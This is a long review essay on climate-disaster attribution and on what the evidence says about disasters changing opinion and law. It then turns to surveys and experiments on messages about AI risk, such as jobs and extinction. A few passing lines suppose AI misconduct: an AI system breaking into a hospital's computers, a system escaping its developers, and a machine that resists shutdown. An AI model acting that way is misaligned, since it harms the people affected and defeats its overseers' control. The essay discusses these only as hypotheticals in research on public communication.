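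Estimates of how much climate change contributed to a disaster used to come after the public had moved on, if they came at all. In January 2003, with the Thames about 30 centimetres from his kitchen door in Oxford, the climate scientist Myles Allen heard on the radio that nobody could attribute that particular flood to greenhouse gases (Tandon 2024, *Q&A*). The following year, he and two colleagues published the first formal attribution of a single event, the European heatwave of summer 2003. Because journals can take months or years to publish a study, World Weather Attribution, which began work in 2015, puts its results online within days or weeks. It has done more than 100 of these rapid studies, 26 of which have also appeared in peer-reviewed journals (World Weather Attribution, *Methods*). The group doesn't always find that climate change was the main cause. For example, it concluded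 that the 2021 food crisis in Madagascar came mainly from poverty, poor infrastructure and dependence on rain-fed farming.

### What the numbers mean

*A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) describes how an event attribution study works. The researchers choose an event, ideally because it did a lot of harm and not because they expect to find that climate change influenced it. They define it by one measurement over a fixed area and period, such as the average maximum temperature over three days. They then use weather records and climate models to estimate the chance, in any one year, of an event at least this extreme in a climate without human emissions (P0) and in today's climate (P1).

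The probability ratio shows how much more common such events have become:

probability ratio = P1 / P0

The attributable fraction is the share of today's events that the cooler climate would not have produced:

attributable fraction = 1 − P0 / P1

A flood that used to have a 1 in 100 chance each year might now have a 1 in 20 chance. The ratio is then 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, and the fraction is 1 − 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.8. Over 1,000 years, the cooler climate would produce about 10 such floods and today's climate about 50, so 40 of the 50, or 80 percent, would be extra.

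People easily misread the 0.8 as meaning that warming caused 80 percent of the water or the damage. Researchers did reason this way about Hurricane Harvey, which hit Texas in 2017. They multiplied damages of about $90 billion by an attributable fraction for the rainfall of about three-quarters, and so attributed $67 billion to climate change. Tandon reports the objection that this treats any storm below the chosen threshold as harmless, when 1.9 metres of water ruins a house about as much as 2 metres does. Some of the researchers behind the Harvey estimate later advised caution too.

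Under certain assumptions, as *DADA* (2015) explains, the fraction equals the probability that warming was a necessary cause, meaning that the flood would not have happened without it. The probability that warming was a sufficient cause is (P1 − P0) / (1 − P0), which in this example is 0.04 / 0.99, or about 4 percent. If one took the years that pass without such a flood in the cooler climate and added the warming, about 4 in 100 of them would have one. So the flood probably wouldn't have happened without climate change, but climate change didn't make it inevitable.

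Campaigners can also choose which number to quote. According to World Weather Attribution, a similar heatwave in June 2003 would have been about 2 °C cooler by day, and such days were about ten times less likely then. The nights would have been only 1.3 °C cooler but were more than a hundred times less likely, presumably because night temperatures vary less from year to year. Philip and colleagues also note that averaging over a larger area raises the ratio, because it smooths out local noise. These choices are legitimate, but "a hundred times more likely" on a poster gives people little idea of how much hotter it got. The calculation also depends on models that can simulate the weather without the greenhouse gases, and nobody has a comparable model of the labour market without AI.

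### Opinion after extreme weather

In 2019 Peter Howe of Utah State University and three colleagues reviewed 73 papers on weather and climate opinion, 59 of which reported some effect. The strength of the evidence depended on how the papers measured experience. In 27 of the 32 papers that relied on people's own accounts, those who reported more extreme weather were also more concerned about climate change or more convinced of it. But people who already worry about the climate are more likely to notice and remember that a summer was strange. Papers that used measured temperatures, rainfall or storm damage found mixed and mostly weak effects. The few that followed opinion over several years generally found little or no effect.

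Heat has the clearest effect. A meta-analysis of 31 estimates from 82,952 people found that each extra 1 °C of local temperature raised worry about climate change by 1.2 percent. If that held for a week 10 °C hotter than usual, worry would rise by about 12 percent. The effect was smaller for behaviour than for beliefs. Howe told Grossmann (2023), in *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change*, that the extra concern in hot periods is very short-lived. People also get used to odd weather. *Extreme weather experience and climate change opinion* (Howe, 2021) cites an analysis of American Twitter posts in which unusual temperatures prompted talk about the weather at first, but soon stopped doing so.

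Disasters may raise support among people who suffer severe harm themselves. Across ten American communities that had been through floods, fires, tornadoes and other disasters, people who reported personal harm were more supportive of climate policy, while damage to the wider neighbourhood made no difference. In a large Norwegian survey, people whose own households had flooded were more worried about climate change, but people who had only seen floods nearby were not. National surveys could find a weak average effect even if the effect on badly harmed people is strong, because such people are few in any country and researchers struggle to reach them. Someone who has just lost a home is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire.

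Even a strong personal reaction to a disaster may not help the climate. In 2019, Californian utilities cut off power across large areas during extreme wildfires, in some places for several days. Howe and colleagues compared residents who had lost power with similar residents who hadn't. Those who had lost power were more likely to want a gas-powered generator and less likely to want an electric car, but the two groups had the same views on climate policy.

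*How to Prove Anything with the Weather* (Quoß and Rudolph, 2026) shows how easily a researcher can find the expected effect. Quoß and Rudolph counted at least 280 plausible measures of extreme weather in published studies, including the number of days above 30 °C, the number of days that are hot for that place and season, and drought. They took a survey that had interviewed almost 3,000 Swiss residents in early 2018 and again in late 2019, after two record-breaking summers, and matched it to the weather at each person's address. They then ran the same analysis with 34 different measures. Extreme weather raised support for stricter climate policy under two measures, lowered it under one, and had no significant effect under the other 31.

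At the 5 percent threshold, 34 tests would produce one or two significant results by chance alone, so three are weak evidence of an effect. People in the worst-hit places did not perceive the weather as more extreme than other people did. Published papers, by contrast, overwhelmingly report that extreme weather raises concern. Quoß and Rudolph suspect that researchers and journals are not publishing null results, and some of the 59 positive papers in Howe's review may have been published because their results were positive.

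### Blaming climate change, and being told to

One possible explanation for these weak results is that extreme weather only matters to people who connect it with climate change. In *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) asked 71,922 people in 68 countries how much climate change had increased the impact of heatwaves, floods, wildfires and other events in their country. The average answer was 3.8 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). People who blamed climate change more were also more supportive of a set of five climate policies.

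Exposure itself predicted very little of the support for the policies. For five of the seven types of event, support was no higher in more exposed countries. Support was higher in countries with more wildfires and lower in countries with more heavy rain, but neither link held after the researchers controlled for land area and general belief in climate change. The comparison is crude because it measures exposure as the share of a country's population that each type of event reaches in an average year, and doesn't identify which respondents had experienced one.

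The result about blame is a correlation, and Cologna and colleagues acknowledge that supporting climate policy could lead people to blame climate change for disasters, rather than the reverse. Someone who already wants higher fuel taxes has a reason to attribute storms to climate change. Something else could also produce both attitudes. The analysis controlled for age, income, politics and similar characteristics, but people who follow a lot of climate news, for example, might both blame climate change and back the policies. An experiment that changed what people believe about a disaster's cause could show whether blame increases support. Interviewing the same people before and after a disaster would also help.

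If blame turned experience into support, exposure should matter most to people who blame climate change. This was true for heatwaves and tropical cyclones, but not for droughts, floods and wildfires. For those disasters, exposure was linked to support mainly among people who did not blame climate change much, while those who did were supportive regardless of exposure.

Support in the survey differed most from one policy to another. While 82 percent of people very much supported protecting forests and land, only 29 percent said the same of higher taxes on fossil fuels and 22 percent of higher taxes on foods such as beef and dairy. No disaster in this literature has shifted opinion by close to 60 points, the largest of these gaps, so the policy a campaigner proposes after a flood probably affects support more than the flood does.

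If blame does cause support, good messages about climate change ought to raise support. *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) pooled 76 controlled experiments on messages and other treatments, with 76,033 participants in total. The average effect on attitudes was g = 0.08 (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.10), which means the average treated participant scored higher than about 53 percent of the control group. The effect was smaller for policy support than for belief in climate change, perhaps because policies cost money.

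The experiments tested scientific consensus, moral and religious appeals, national security, the economy and psychological distance, but Rode and colleagues could not show that any type worked better than the rest. They estimated that the true effect in a new experiment would most likely fall between −0.04 and 0.19, so a new type of message is unlikely to do much better. Messages meant to make people doubt climate change had a stronger average effect than messages meant to convince them. A campaign could therefore lose ground to a well-funded opponent even if both sides are equally skilled. However, these experiments tested individual treatments, and years of news coverage could have a larger effect.

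### Fires, floods and elections

Votes measure support for climate policy better than surveys do, because a survey answer commits people to nothing. *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Hazlett and Mildenberger, 2020) compared votes on four costly environmental ballot measures in California places that fires had and had not recently reached. Support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points within 5 kilometres of a fire. This increase, one of the largest effects in the field, came almost entirely from areas that lean Democratic.

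One of the measures was Proposition 87 in 2006, which would have taxed oil producers to fund $4 billion of clean energy spending. Californians rejected it by about 55 to 45 percent. A gain of 5 or 6 points among people near a fire could not have changed the result, because too few voters live that close to one.

Politicians follow the same partisan pattern. Howe describes a study in which Democratic state legislators in the US were more likely to sponsor climate bills after unusual local temperatures, while Republicans were not. Between 2008 and 2020, people in nearly every state came to see climate change as more harmful and more important. Support for climate policy rose in Democratic-leaning states but stayed flat or fell in Republican-leaning ones. Extreme weather seems mostly to reinforce people's existing leanings.

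The German floods of July 2021 were close to an ideal test because they killed more than 180 people in the west of the country two months before a federal election in which the Green Party was a serious contender. Hilbig and Riaz, in *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, tracked monthly opinion in a survey of more than 600,000 Germans and analysed election results by municipality. The floods had a negligible effect on local people's concern about the climate and on their votes for the Greens. Even in the worst-hit region, the shift towards the Greens was only about 2 points larger than in unflooded counties in the same state. The politicians who gained were incumbents promising money for reconstruction.

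Support for the Greens jumped across Germany straight after the floods, probably because people everywhere had seen the flooding on television, but it returned to its earlier level within weeks. Most studies would miss a nationwide jump like this, because they compare flooded places with dry ones and find no difference if support rises equally in both. In Germany, at least, the effect faded before election day.

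Findings on the local effect differ. Cologna and colleagues list another paper on the same election, Garside and Zhai's *If not now, when?*, among the studies in which extreme weather increased support for green parties or climate policy. A later survey let people in flooded and dry districts donate real money. Climate Matters' *Linking climate and extreme weather* reports that, in this survey, people who had lived through the floods were not necessarily more supportive of climate protection.

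Studies of many places over many years are more encouraging for supporters of climate policy. Euronews (2022) reported on research combining European opinion surveys, election results and weather records, which found that unusual heat and dry spells increased votes for green parties, though by very different amounts in different parts of Europe. *Climate Politics in the United States* (Bombardini, Finan and colleagues, 2025) used precinct results from 2000 to 2020 and found that Democrats gained votes where the local climate had changed. Leonardo Baccini and Lucas Leemann found that Swiss voters who had recently experienced a local disaster were more likely to back climate protection in referendums, but the difference had disappeared ten months after the disaster.

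The reaction may be muted partly because most voters are never among the victims. *How Much do People Care about Climate Natural Disasters?* (2026) estimates from international data that doubling the number of natural disasters in a region would lower average life satisfaction there by less than one percentage point. If so, most people have little personal reason to accept an expensive policy, even when a disaster is terrible for its victims.

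Disasters can also help politicians who oppose climate policy. *Voting and Climate Change* reports that the storm Vaia, which devastated mountain areas of north-eastern Italy in 2018, increased support for a radical-right incumbent. In the summer of 2026, after Europe's fifth major heatwave of the year, an analyst at Europe Elects saw no boost for green parties in the polls, while radical-right parties had the support of about 30 percent of voters across the EU. *How far-right parties are using extreme weather events to boost their cause* (Sherlock, 2026) reports that Jordan Bardella of France's National Rally promised millions of air conditioners, and that a spokesperson for Vox in Spain blamed the wildfires on environmental rules that restrict logging and grazing. Immigration and distrust of politics explain most of these parties' support, so the heat was at most an additional factor. But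 Bardella's offer was local, concrete and immediate, as climate communicators advise, and it had nothing to do with emissions.

### When does a disaster lead to a law?

Political scientists call events that put an issue in front of a government "focusing events". Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in the 1990s, applied it to events that are sudden, fairly rare and harmful, that hit a particular place or group, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Such an event makes a problem hard to ignore for a while and gives groups that have wanted a change for years a chance to push their solution, though it rarely gives anyone a new idea. On this theory, a bigger disaster should have a larger effect.

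The evidence on climate policy is discouraging. Wappenhans and colleagues examined 260,000 press releases from 68 parties in nine European countries between 2010 and 2020 to see how parties responded to deadly extreme weather. According to LSE (2025), only green parties paid more attention to the environment, and only for about a week. Press releases are far easier to produce than laws, so a party that won't issue one about the environment after a disaster is unlikely to legislate. LSE adds that other politicians discussed the disasters, but not in terms of climate change.

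*Extreme weather and climate policy* (Rowan, 2022) found that neither temperature shocks nor natural disasters led the countries they hit to adopt reforms to cut emissions between 1990 and 2018, although governments passed more climate laws over the period. The study tested about ten outcomes, including the number of climate laws, carbon prices, treaties ratified and climate finance provided. The result was the same in democracies and autocracies, and in rich and poor countries.

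*Defocusing disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) suggests that the worst disasters may even delay climate laws. In the paper's model, a disaster makes voters more afraid of the next one, so they want the government to do more about emissions. But it also destroys part of the economy's output and leaves the government with a bill for rebuilding, which makes money for cutting emissions harder to spare. Policy can still get stronger after a moderate disaster because voters are more afraid. After a severe one, the lack of money can hold policy back even though voters are more worried than ever.

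Galanis and colleagues use the example of a series of windstorms that hit Western Europe in 1990. Extreme weather that year cost Luxembourg 3 percent of its GDP, more than any other country in the comparison. The share of its people who were seriously concerned about global warming rose by 30 percent between 1989 and 1991. Yet Luxembourg was the only one of these countries that did not pass climate laws more often in the following two decades than in the 1980s. The case illustrates how a government can run out of money and time just when the public is most willing to listen. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a handful of countries and a period in which much else happened, and Galanis and colleagues call it an illustration, not a definitive test.

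After a disaster, governments protect people from the next one. Philip and colleagues note that Paris and Barcelona adopted heat plans after the deadly summer of 2003, and that deaths from high temperatures there later more than halved, while cities without such plans saw no improvement or got worse. These plans saved lives but did not address emissions.

The disasters that shifted climate votes were recent and nearby, and the people who responded mostly leaned towards climate policy already. In California and Switzerland, people were also voting on a specific proposal, which is rare in the months after a flood. Rowan thinks laws pass when the groups in favour have become stronger than the groups against. He is more hopeful about protests and lawsuits than about the effect of extreme weather, though he thinks linking disasters to climate change may still help hold the groups in favour together.

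In the research on focusing events, the clearest example of a disaster leading to new policy is the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The tanker ran aground off Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been arguing over liability for oil spills for more than a decade. In August 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which raised the limits on shipowners' liability and began to phase out single-hull tankers. Nobody could dispute where the oil had come from, environmental groups were ready, and much of the bill had been written before the spill. Birkland later concluded that natural disasters teach policymakers less reliably than man-made ones do. An AI system that broke into a hospital's computers would in this respect be more like the Exxon Valdez than like a heatwave, provided that investigators could show whose system it was and that a bill had already been drafted.

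## Do people respond better to messages about jobs than about extinction?

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation ran a survey with the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They asked 1,063 Americans which warnings about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Warnings about jobs did best and warnings about extinction did worst. Other researchers have found that people who read or hear about extinction do change their minds, at least for a while. These results are compatible, because a warning can persuade people even if other warnings are more likely to make them act.

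### Eighteen warnings, four at a time

The three organisations tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This method, called best-worst scaling or MaxDiff, makes people choose between messages, because people who rate them one by one tend to give nearly all of them high marks.

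The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the 1,063 people. Suppose people picked a message about layoffs as the most compelling 1,200 times and as the least compelling 600 times. Its score would be (1,200 − 600) / 3,500, or about 0.17. A message about extinction picked as the most compelling 600 times and as the least compelling 1,100 times would score about −0.14. If everyone chose at random, every message would score roughly 0.

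Each question in this method has one winner and one loser, so the scores average out at about zero. Some messages would therefore have scored above zero and others below it, whether all 18 or none would have prompted people to visit their representative's office. The score also reflects how consistently people prefer a message, not how strongly. If every respondent found layoffs very slightly more compelling than extinction, layoffs would win every time the two appeared together.

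### Where extinction came last

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average. Trippenbach and colleagues, who published the results, call it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but their breakdown shows it last or second-last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

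Three messages per theme are a small sample of what a campaigner could say. One mental health message, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made its user doubt what was real, lowered that theme's average score, which would otherwise have been about zero. The wording of the extinction messages may have affected their score as much.

The moderate score for weapons of mass destruction suggests that people will listen to some warnings about catastrophe. Hardly any Americans have lived through an attack with such a weapon, but most can picture one. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes similar evidence from a study in which the most compelling story was about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI. That story was hypothetical and set in the future, while the others came from real news reports. This is weak evidence, because the effect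 of identifiable victims has shrunk in later research, but it suggests that extinction messages may be less effective because they are vague as well as because they are about extinction.

The results by age also cast doubt on the idea that people respond to messages about jobs because they fear for their own. Messages about jobs and children did best among people aged 65 and over, most of whom have retired. People without children ranked the messages about children second. Many respondents were presumably thinking of their families or of society in general. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction ranked low because people avoid thinking about death, have a poor grasp of exponential growth and have nothing personal to relate extinction to, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for this in the case of AI.

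All three organisations take catastrophic risk seriously, so they had no obvious motive for making extinction look unimportant. But they did have a strategy to support, and most of the paper's argument for starting with everyday harms comes before the test results.

### Ten thousand people in five countries

Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. It found that 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69 percent worried about their child having a romantic relationship with an AI. Only 31 percent of all respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as part of an economy and a political system that already treat them badly, rather than as a separate problem. This may be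 why women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average.

The foundation also looked for the people a campaign could most easily mobilise. It asked respondents to place themselves between pairs of opposing statements on 15 topics, statistically sorted them into 20 groups with similar answers, and picked out five groups that were worried about AI and more likely than average to take part in politics. The paper focuses on two of them. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20 million people across the five countries, use AI a great deal and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians", an estimated 31 million, are older and better off, and think their own jobs are fairly safe. They worry about future generations and about AI in warfare and politics, and 60 percent of them say there is too little regulation. Warning people that they could lose their own jobs seems a poor way to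 reach this larger group.

### Do people know what would persuade them?

Respondents in the Seismic test only predicted whether they would sign a petition or call a representative, and research on persuasion gives some reason to doubt such predictions. The test also had no untreated group, so it can't show whether any of the messages changed anyone's mind.

What people say they prefer can be a poor guide to what they respond to. Before Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group, advertised a series of local talks, people in focus groups said they preferred a polite invitation. Researchers then showed different versions of the advertisement at random to more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that versions urgently telling people to come got more clicks than polite ones, and that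 pictures of climate damage such as flooding got more clicks than pictures of protests. Clicking on an advertisement is a small commitment, but it is a measure of behaviour rather than stated preference.

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared people's guesses about the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues with the measured effects. People who worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups did no better than members of the public (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024), and neither group did much better than chance (Cosmos, *No-one is good at judging spin*). These participants judged how well messages work in general, while Seismic's respondents judged what would move them personally, which may be easier.

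Health campaigners often test posters and advertisements by asking people how persuasive they are, and have argued for years about whether this is a good test. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007), a meta-analysis, found such judgements useful, especially where real effects are hard to measure. People who think a message is effective tend to be more persuaded by it. But *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) points out that this correlation can't show which of two messages works better.

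Suppose two people, Ann and Bob, rate two messages out of 10, and a researcher measures how far each message shifts their opinions.

| | Ann's rating | Ann's shift | Bob's rating | Bob's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message about jobs | 6 | 1 point | 8 | 2 points |
| Message about extinction | 3 | 3 points | 5 | 4 points |

Bob rates each message higher and also changes his mind more, so ratings and persuasion go together across people. Yet both people prefer the message about jobs and are more persuaded by the one about extinction. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared people's judgments with actual persuasion for 151 pairs of messages from earlier studies. The message judged more persuasive was in fact more persuasive in only 58 percent of the pairs, when chance would give 50 percent. A large and consistent preference, like the one for jobs over extinction, may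 well be a better guide than that average, but the Seismic test can't confirm this.

A better test need not be expensive, because a survey experiment that measures only attitudes may be enough. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) drew on 317 studies and found that the differences between messages were very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This may not always hold. In two recent experiments with almost 15,000 people, chatbots persuaded many participants to sign real petitions, but the chatbots' effects on attitudes didn't predict their effects on behaviour.

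Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, planned a survey experiment on messages about AI. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes showing people different harms, from job losses to existential risk, and then giving them the chance to sign a petition or join a campaign. Extinction also came last in the British trial, so Seismic's result is harder to dismiss as a quirk of best-worst scaling.

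### What happens when people read about extinction

A message that ranks last may still be worth using if it persuades people more than no message does. Researchers need a control group that sees no message to test this.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to talk about social issues, ran three survey experiments on AI with 7,867 American adults, described in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). In each experiment, some people read a short message, which stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds, while a control group went straight to the questions. The design is stronger than Seismic's, but the messages were about bias, such as an algorithm that repeatedly sends police to the same neighbourhoods because past arrests happened there. None of them compared jobs with extinction. The experiments took place between July 2022 and March 2023, beginning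 before the release of ChatGPT, so people's answers may be out of date.

In a pilot with 250 people, the institute tested five definitions of AI as a process for finding patterns in data. The two best definitions made people less likely to think of AI as sentient or conscious, which suits a campaign about biased algorithms but may not suit a warning about loss of control. Although a system doesn't have to be conscious to escape its developers, someone who has just learned that AI is a pattern-finding process may find an escape harder to imagine.

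A master's student at Oxford tested messages about existential risk in a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans. The student wrote three articles on how AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One article was frightening, one was hopeful and described efforts to reduce the danger, and one moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of them. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, similar to the one that approves medicines in the US. The frightening article produced the largest increases in people's estimates of the risk and in support for a six-month pause in AI development. On a 7-point scale, 9 percent of its readers rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group.

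Support for regulation was highest among people who read the hopeful article, though the differences between the three articles weren't statistically significant. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about d = 0.23, and could easily have missed a smaller one. People who read the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work, and both this belief and fear were associated with support for it. A campaigner might reasonably try to frighten people about the danger and then give them a reason to think a law would help.

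The experiment used only one article per emotion, and the articles also differed in content and credibility, which limits what it can prove. None of the articles was about jobs, and the student called much of the analysis exploratory. But the experiment does contradict the claim that people simply shut out talk of extinction, because those who read about it became more worried and more favourable to regulation. Those who read the purely frightening or purely hopeful version were also more likely to say they would look for information or talk to others about the risks.

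Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had much longer to make the case at a Harvard event in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent.

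The jump in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent or 60–80 percent, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times. Those who knew least about the subject changed their minds the most.

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
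|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and 93 percent already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent in a 2023 national poll with the same wording. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys, there was no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, who was also one of the researchers. The talk probably persuaded some newcomers, but it's unclear whether it would persuade people who were reluctant to attend.

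### A fall in concern that Seismic didn't measure

Campaigners who want to stop opening with extinction sometimes claim that the message is losing its force. In 2026, a claim circulated that Seismic had found concern about losing control of AI falling from 67 percent to 36 percent in two years. Seismic ran its five-country survey only once, so that survey alone can't show a fall. The comparison needs an earlier survey, and if another pollster asked a different question in different countries, those differences could explain some or all of the drop.

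Trippenbach and colleagues draw on the same survey but describe no such collapse. They write that concern about loss of control was holding steady at around 60 percent in various polls. They also mention some polls that suggest a decline in worry about AI harms in general, and others that show growing worry about particular harms such as job loss and deepfakes. Concern is therefore better described as steady up to mid-2025, which is still bad news for people who had spent those years trying to raise it.

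The 60 percent may include people who fear losing control to a handful of companies that nobody can vote out, as well as people who fear a machine that resists shutdown. AI safety researchers would like the figure to reflect the second fear. In Seismic's focus groups, Tech-Positive Urbanites talked about AI as part of a wider loss of control, and then complained about exploitation and "tech bros" who see only dollar signs.

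### Which danger should come first?

People who favour starting the case for regulation with everyday harms also point to turnout. PauseAI, an international group that campaigns on extinction risk, held what it called its biggest protest in London in February 2026, and by one account about 300 people came. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town.

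The comparison isn't quite fair, because signing a petition takes a minute and a march takes most of a day. The number of marchers is also disputed. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer who took part on 28 February describes "thousands" of people. The lower number may cover only PauseAI's supporters, since PauseAI was one of three groups behind the march, and a volunteer for a protest movement may overestimate the crowd. The volunteer came as a mother and as a creative worker who depends on technology. Whichever number is right, a crowd with such mixed motives is poor evidence of how people respond to messages about extinction alone.

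People who lead with extinction have a moral argument as well as a tactical one. They believe the public has a right to know about the danger, as it did with climate change in the 1990s, and that communicators shouldn't decide for others what they can bear. Leading with jobs could also seem dishonest, because a voter who joins a campaign about jobs and later learns that its organisers mainly fear extinction may wonder what else they kept back.

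Some campaigners use milder words. A volunteer who canvassed in New York for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate with an AI safety agenda, found voters surprisingly willing to discuss the possibility that "we could lose control over it". The volunteer avoided saying that everyone would die soon, believing this would only discourage them. Others who heard the story doubted that the voters had understood "control" as the volunteer did. This is one canvasser's impression of people who were willing to stop and talk, but it shows that campaigners can raise loss of control without focusing on extinction.

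Campaigns may also have less need to choose between the two messages than the argument suggests. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with jobs and other current problems and ending with catastrophe. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in experiments that reading about existential risk doesn't reduce people's concern about immediate harms.

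### Parliamentarians and everyone else

The best evidence for leading with extinction comes from politicians. ControlAI, with a team of three in Britain, persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to support AI safety measures publicly. That is less than a tenth of the roughly 1,400 members of the two houses, but it is a lot for a team of three. Even some critics of the extinction message admire the campaign. They would talk to legislators about catastrophe and to the public about jobs, children and electricity bills.

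Legislators and voters may need separate messages. Legislators already deal with unlikely but terrible events, for instance when they vote on defence or pandemic planning. They can question an expert in person, and they risk little by expressing concern publicly. But any difference in response may come from how much time people had rather than who they were. Respondents in the Seismic test saw a few lines on a screen. The Harvard audience had an hour, with objections and questions, and members of the public who knew little about the subject changed their minds. Nobody seems to have tested the same messages in the same format on legislators and voters, so the case for separate messages rests mostly on campaigners' intuition, which has a poor record.

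Even a politician who has signed a statement may not spend time on a bill unless voters ask for one, and a campaign about jobs is meant to get them to ask. But in Seismic's own focus groups, people who cared deeply about losing their jobs rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

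## Do warnings of job loss change what people want from government?

Several research teams have tested whether fear of losing a job makes people want the government to act. They warned some people about AI's effect on work, then asked what the government should do. The warnings tended to make people a little more worried but changed their policy views less often. When views did change, people mostly wanted help for workers or restrictions on automation.

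### One warning, three dates

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that, according to experts, advances in machine learning and robotics could replace many kinds of workers, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. One group read that this AI would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. A control group saw no timeline. Everyone then said when they expected machines to take over their own job and other people's, how worried they were, and whether they supported policies such as a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), money for retraining, and limits on automation.

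The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three warnings, taken together, raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change policy preferences. Moving the date closer generally did not increase concern or support for any of the policies. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 warning significantly increased worry about job loss on its own.

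Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more believable. In early 2024, someone with a steady job in a school or hospital had good reason to doubt that a machine could replace her within two years. But the researchers didn't test how believable people found the forecasts. Chance could also explain the pattern. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. A comparison between one warning and the control group would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.16, and would often miss a smaller one. Even if all three warnings had the same small effect, one result could easily be statistically significant while the other two were not.

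Credibility doesn't explain the result on policy either. People who read the 2060 warning became more worried, so they presumably took it somewhat seriously, yet they wanted much the same policies as everyone else. A more believable date might therefore alarm more people without increasing support for a law.

### A number for your own job

For *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) surveyed 4,284 American workers and jobseekers aged 24 to 54 in March and April 2022. They asked how likely each person was to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was about 35 percent. About half of the participants then saw an estimate of the risk for people in their occupation and how it compared with their own answer, in red if the estimate was higher and in green if it was lower. The rest saw no estimate.

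Golin and Rauh took these estimates from a 2020 survey in which workers guessed their own risk, and averaged the guesses for each occupation. They told some participants that the figure came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, where researchers had analysed the survey, and told others that it came from people in similar jobs. The stated source made no clear difference to the results, which is mild evidence that a more authoritative messenger wouldn't make a weak warning more effective.

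The size of the surprise mattered more. Golin and Rauh combined people's preferred taxes on income and robots, unemployment benefits, early retirement rules and basic income into one measure of support for redistribution. Their main result is roughly

change in support = 0.06 + 0.22 × (figure shown − own estimate),

with support in standard deviations and the two risks as fractions. Suppose a bookkeeper thinks her risk is 30 percent and then reads that it is 50 percent. Her support for redistribution should rise by 0.06 + 0.22 × 0.2, or about 0.10 standard deviations, half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. The news was only 2.4 percentage points worse than the average participant expected, so the average effect was about 0.06, and it was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent threshold.

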